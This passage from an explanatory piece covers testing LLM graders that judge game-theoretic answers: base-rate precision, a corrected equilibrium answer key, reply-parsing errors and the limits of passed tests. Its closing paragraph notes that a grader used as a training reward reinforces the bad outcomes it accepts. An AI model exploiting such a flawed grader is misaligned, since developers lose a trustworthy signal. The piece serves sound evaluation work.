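In the example, this is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. Reducing f from 10% to 1% raises it to 91%. Increasing t from 90% to 100% with f still at 10% raises it only to 53%, so a developer who wants trustworthy acceptances should first reduce wrong ones.

Equilibria can be much rarer than one in ten. In a ten-by-ten game with random payoffs and no ties, each cell has a 1 in 100 chance of being a pure equilibrium, because P1's payoff must be the highest of the ten in its column and P2's must be the highest of the ten in its row. If the same grader judged randomly chosen cells from such games, one in twelve of its acceptances would be correct.

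A test with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes would not reveal this problem, because 90% of the grader's acceptances would be correct. Such a test is still useful for estimating t and f, but the developer then has to combine those rates with the share of good outcomes expected in use.

### Checking the answer key

The answers used to test a grader can be wrong too. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* reports such an error in earlier work by the same team. In the team's bluffing game, two players each get a private number from 1 to 6, claim a number at least that high, and set a threshold above which they challenge the other's claim. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. A player who catches a bluff gains 4, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2, and the other gains 2.

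In the profile they first took as the equilibrium, players with a 1, 2 or 3 sometimes claimed 6 and were otherwise honest. Everyone challenged claims of 5 or 6. The audit found that a player could gain about 1.05 points a round by deviating from this profile, which yielded only about 1.40.

Working through the payoffs shows two ways to gain:

- Nobody bluffs with a 5, so challenging a 5 always costs 2 points. The other player claims 5 in a sixth of rounds, and leaving those claims alone saves about 0.33 points a round.
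- Nobody challenges a 4, so a player with a low number can safely claim 4 instead of being honest or getting caught claiming 6. That gains another 0.72 points a round.

A grader that correctly rejected this profile would have lost marks under the old answer key.

The researchers then solved the game exactly with Gambit and used a separate program to confirm that no player could gain by deviating from the new profile. They also checked the expected payoffs against an independent calculation and tested the solver on games they could solve by hand, including matching pennies. Anyone making an answer key for equilibria can at least calculate the exploitability of each profile, which would have exposed the original mistake immediately.

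Errors also occur when software reads models' replies. In the same project, some models used up their token limit before answering, and the software recorded a default move instead. In an auction game, the default was the equilibrium bid. This default replaced 89% of Kimi K2's bids, so the model appeared to play extremely well even though it mostly gave no usable answer. A grader's software should record an unreadable reply as missing, never as a yes or a no.

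Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found similar problems when they read transcripts of negotiations between model agents. Their software counted 3 of 30 negotiations as failures, but two had ended in agreements that it didn't recognize. In an auction experiment, an early version took the first number in a reply as the bid, even when that number came from the model's reasoning.

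### What a passed test justifies

A grader that correctly rejects all 100 bad outcomes in a test could still have a true wrong-acceptance rate of about 3%, because a grader with that rate would reject all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). In the earlier example with 100 good and 900 bad outcomes, a 3% rate would mean 27 wrong acceptances alongside 90 correct ones. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1%, a test needs about 300 bad outcomes, all correctly rejected, and they have to resemble the ones the grader will see in use.

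The result applies to one model with one prompt, on games of similar size and presentation. Passing a test on two-by-two tables is some reason to trust a grader on other two-by-two tables, but not on games described as stories, ten-by-ten games or repeated games where it is given only the moves. The grader should be tested again whenever the underlying model changes.

Passing one standard is also weak evidence of passing another. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always a best strategy. Two Llama models both produced the efficient result in all 30 trials, with the item going to the bidder who valued it most. The winner bid its true value of 90 every time with one model, but only once with the other.

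A test for Nash equilibrium could also miss an untruthful bid. Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value the item at 90, 65 and 40. If the first bids 80 and the others bid their true values, the first still wins and pays 65. No bidder can gain by changing only their own bid, so the bids are a Nash equilibrium.

If the grader's verdicts will serve as rewards, the developer should test it before training and keep checking a sample of accepted outcomes with a solver or a person during training. This is because training changes which outcomes the grader has to judge and reinforces any bad ones the grader accepts. The developer should add any mistakes found to the test.
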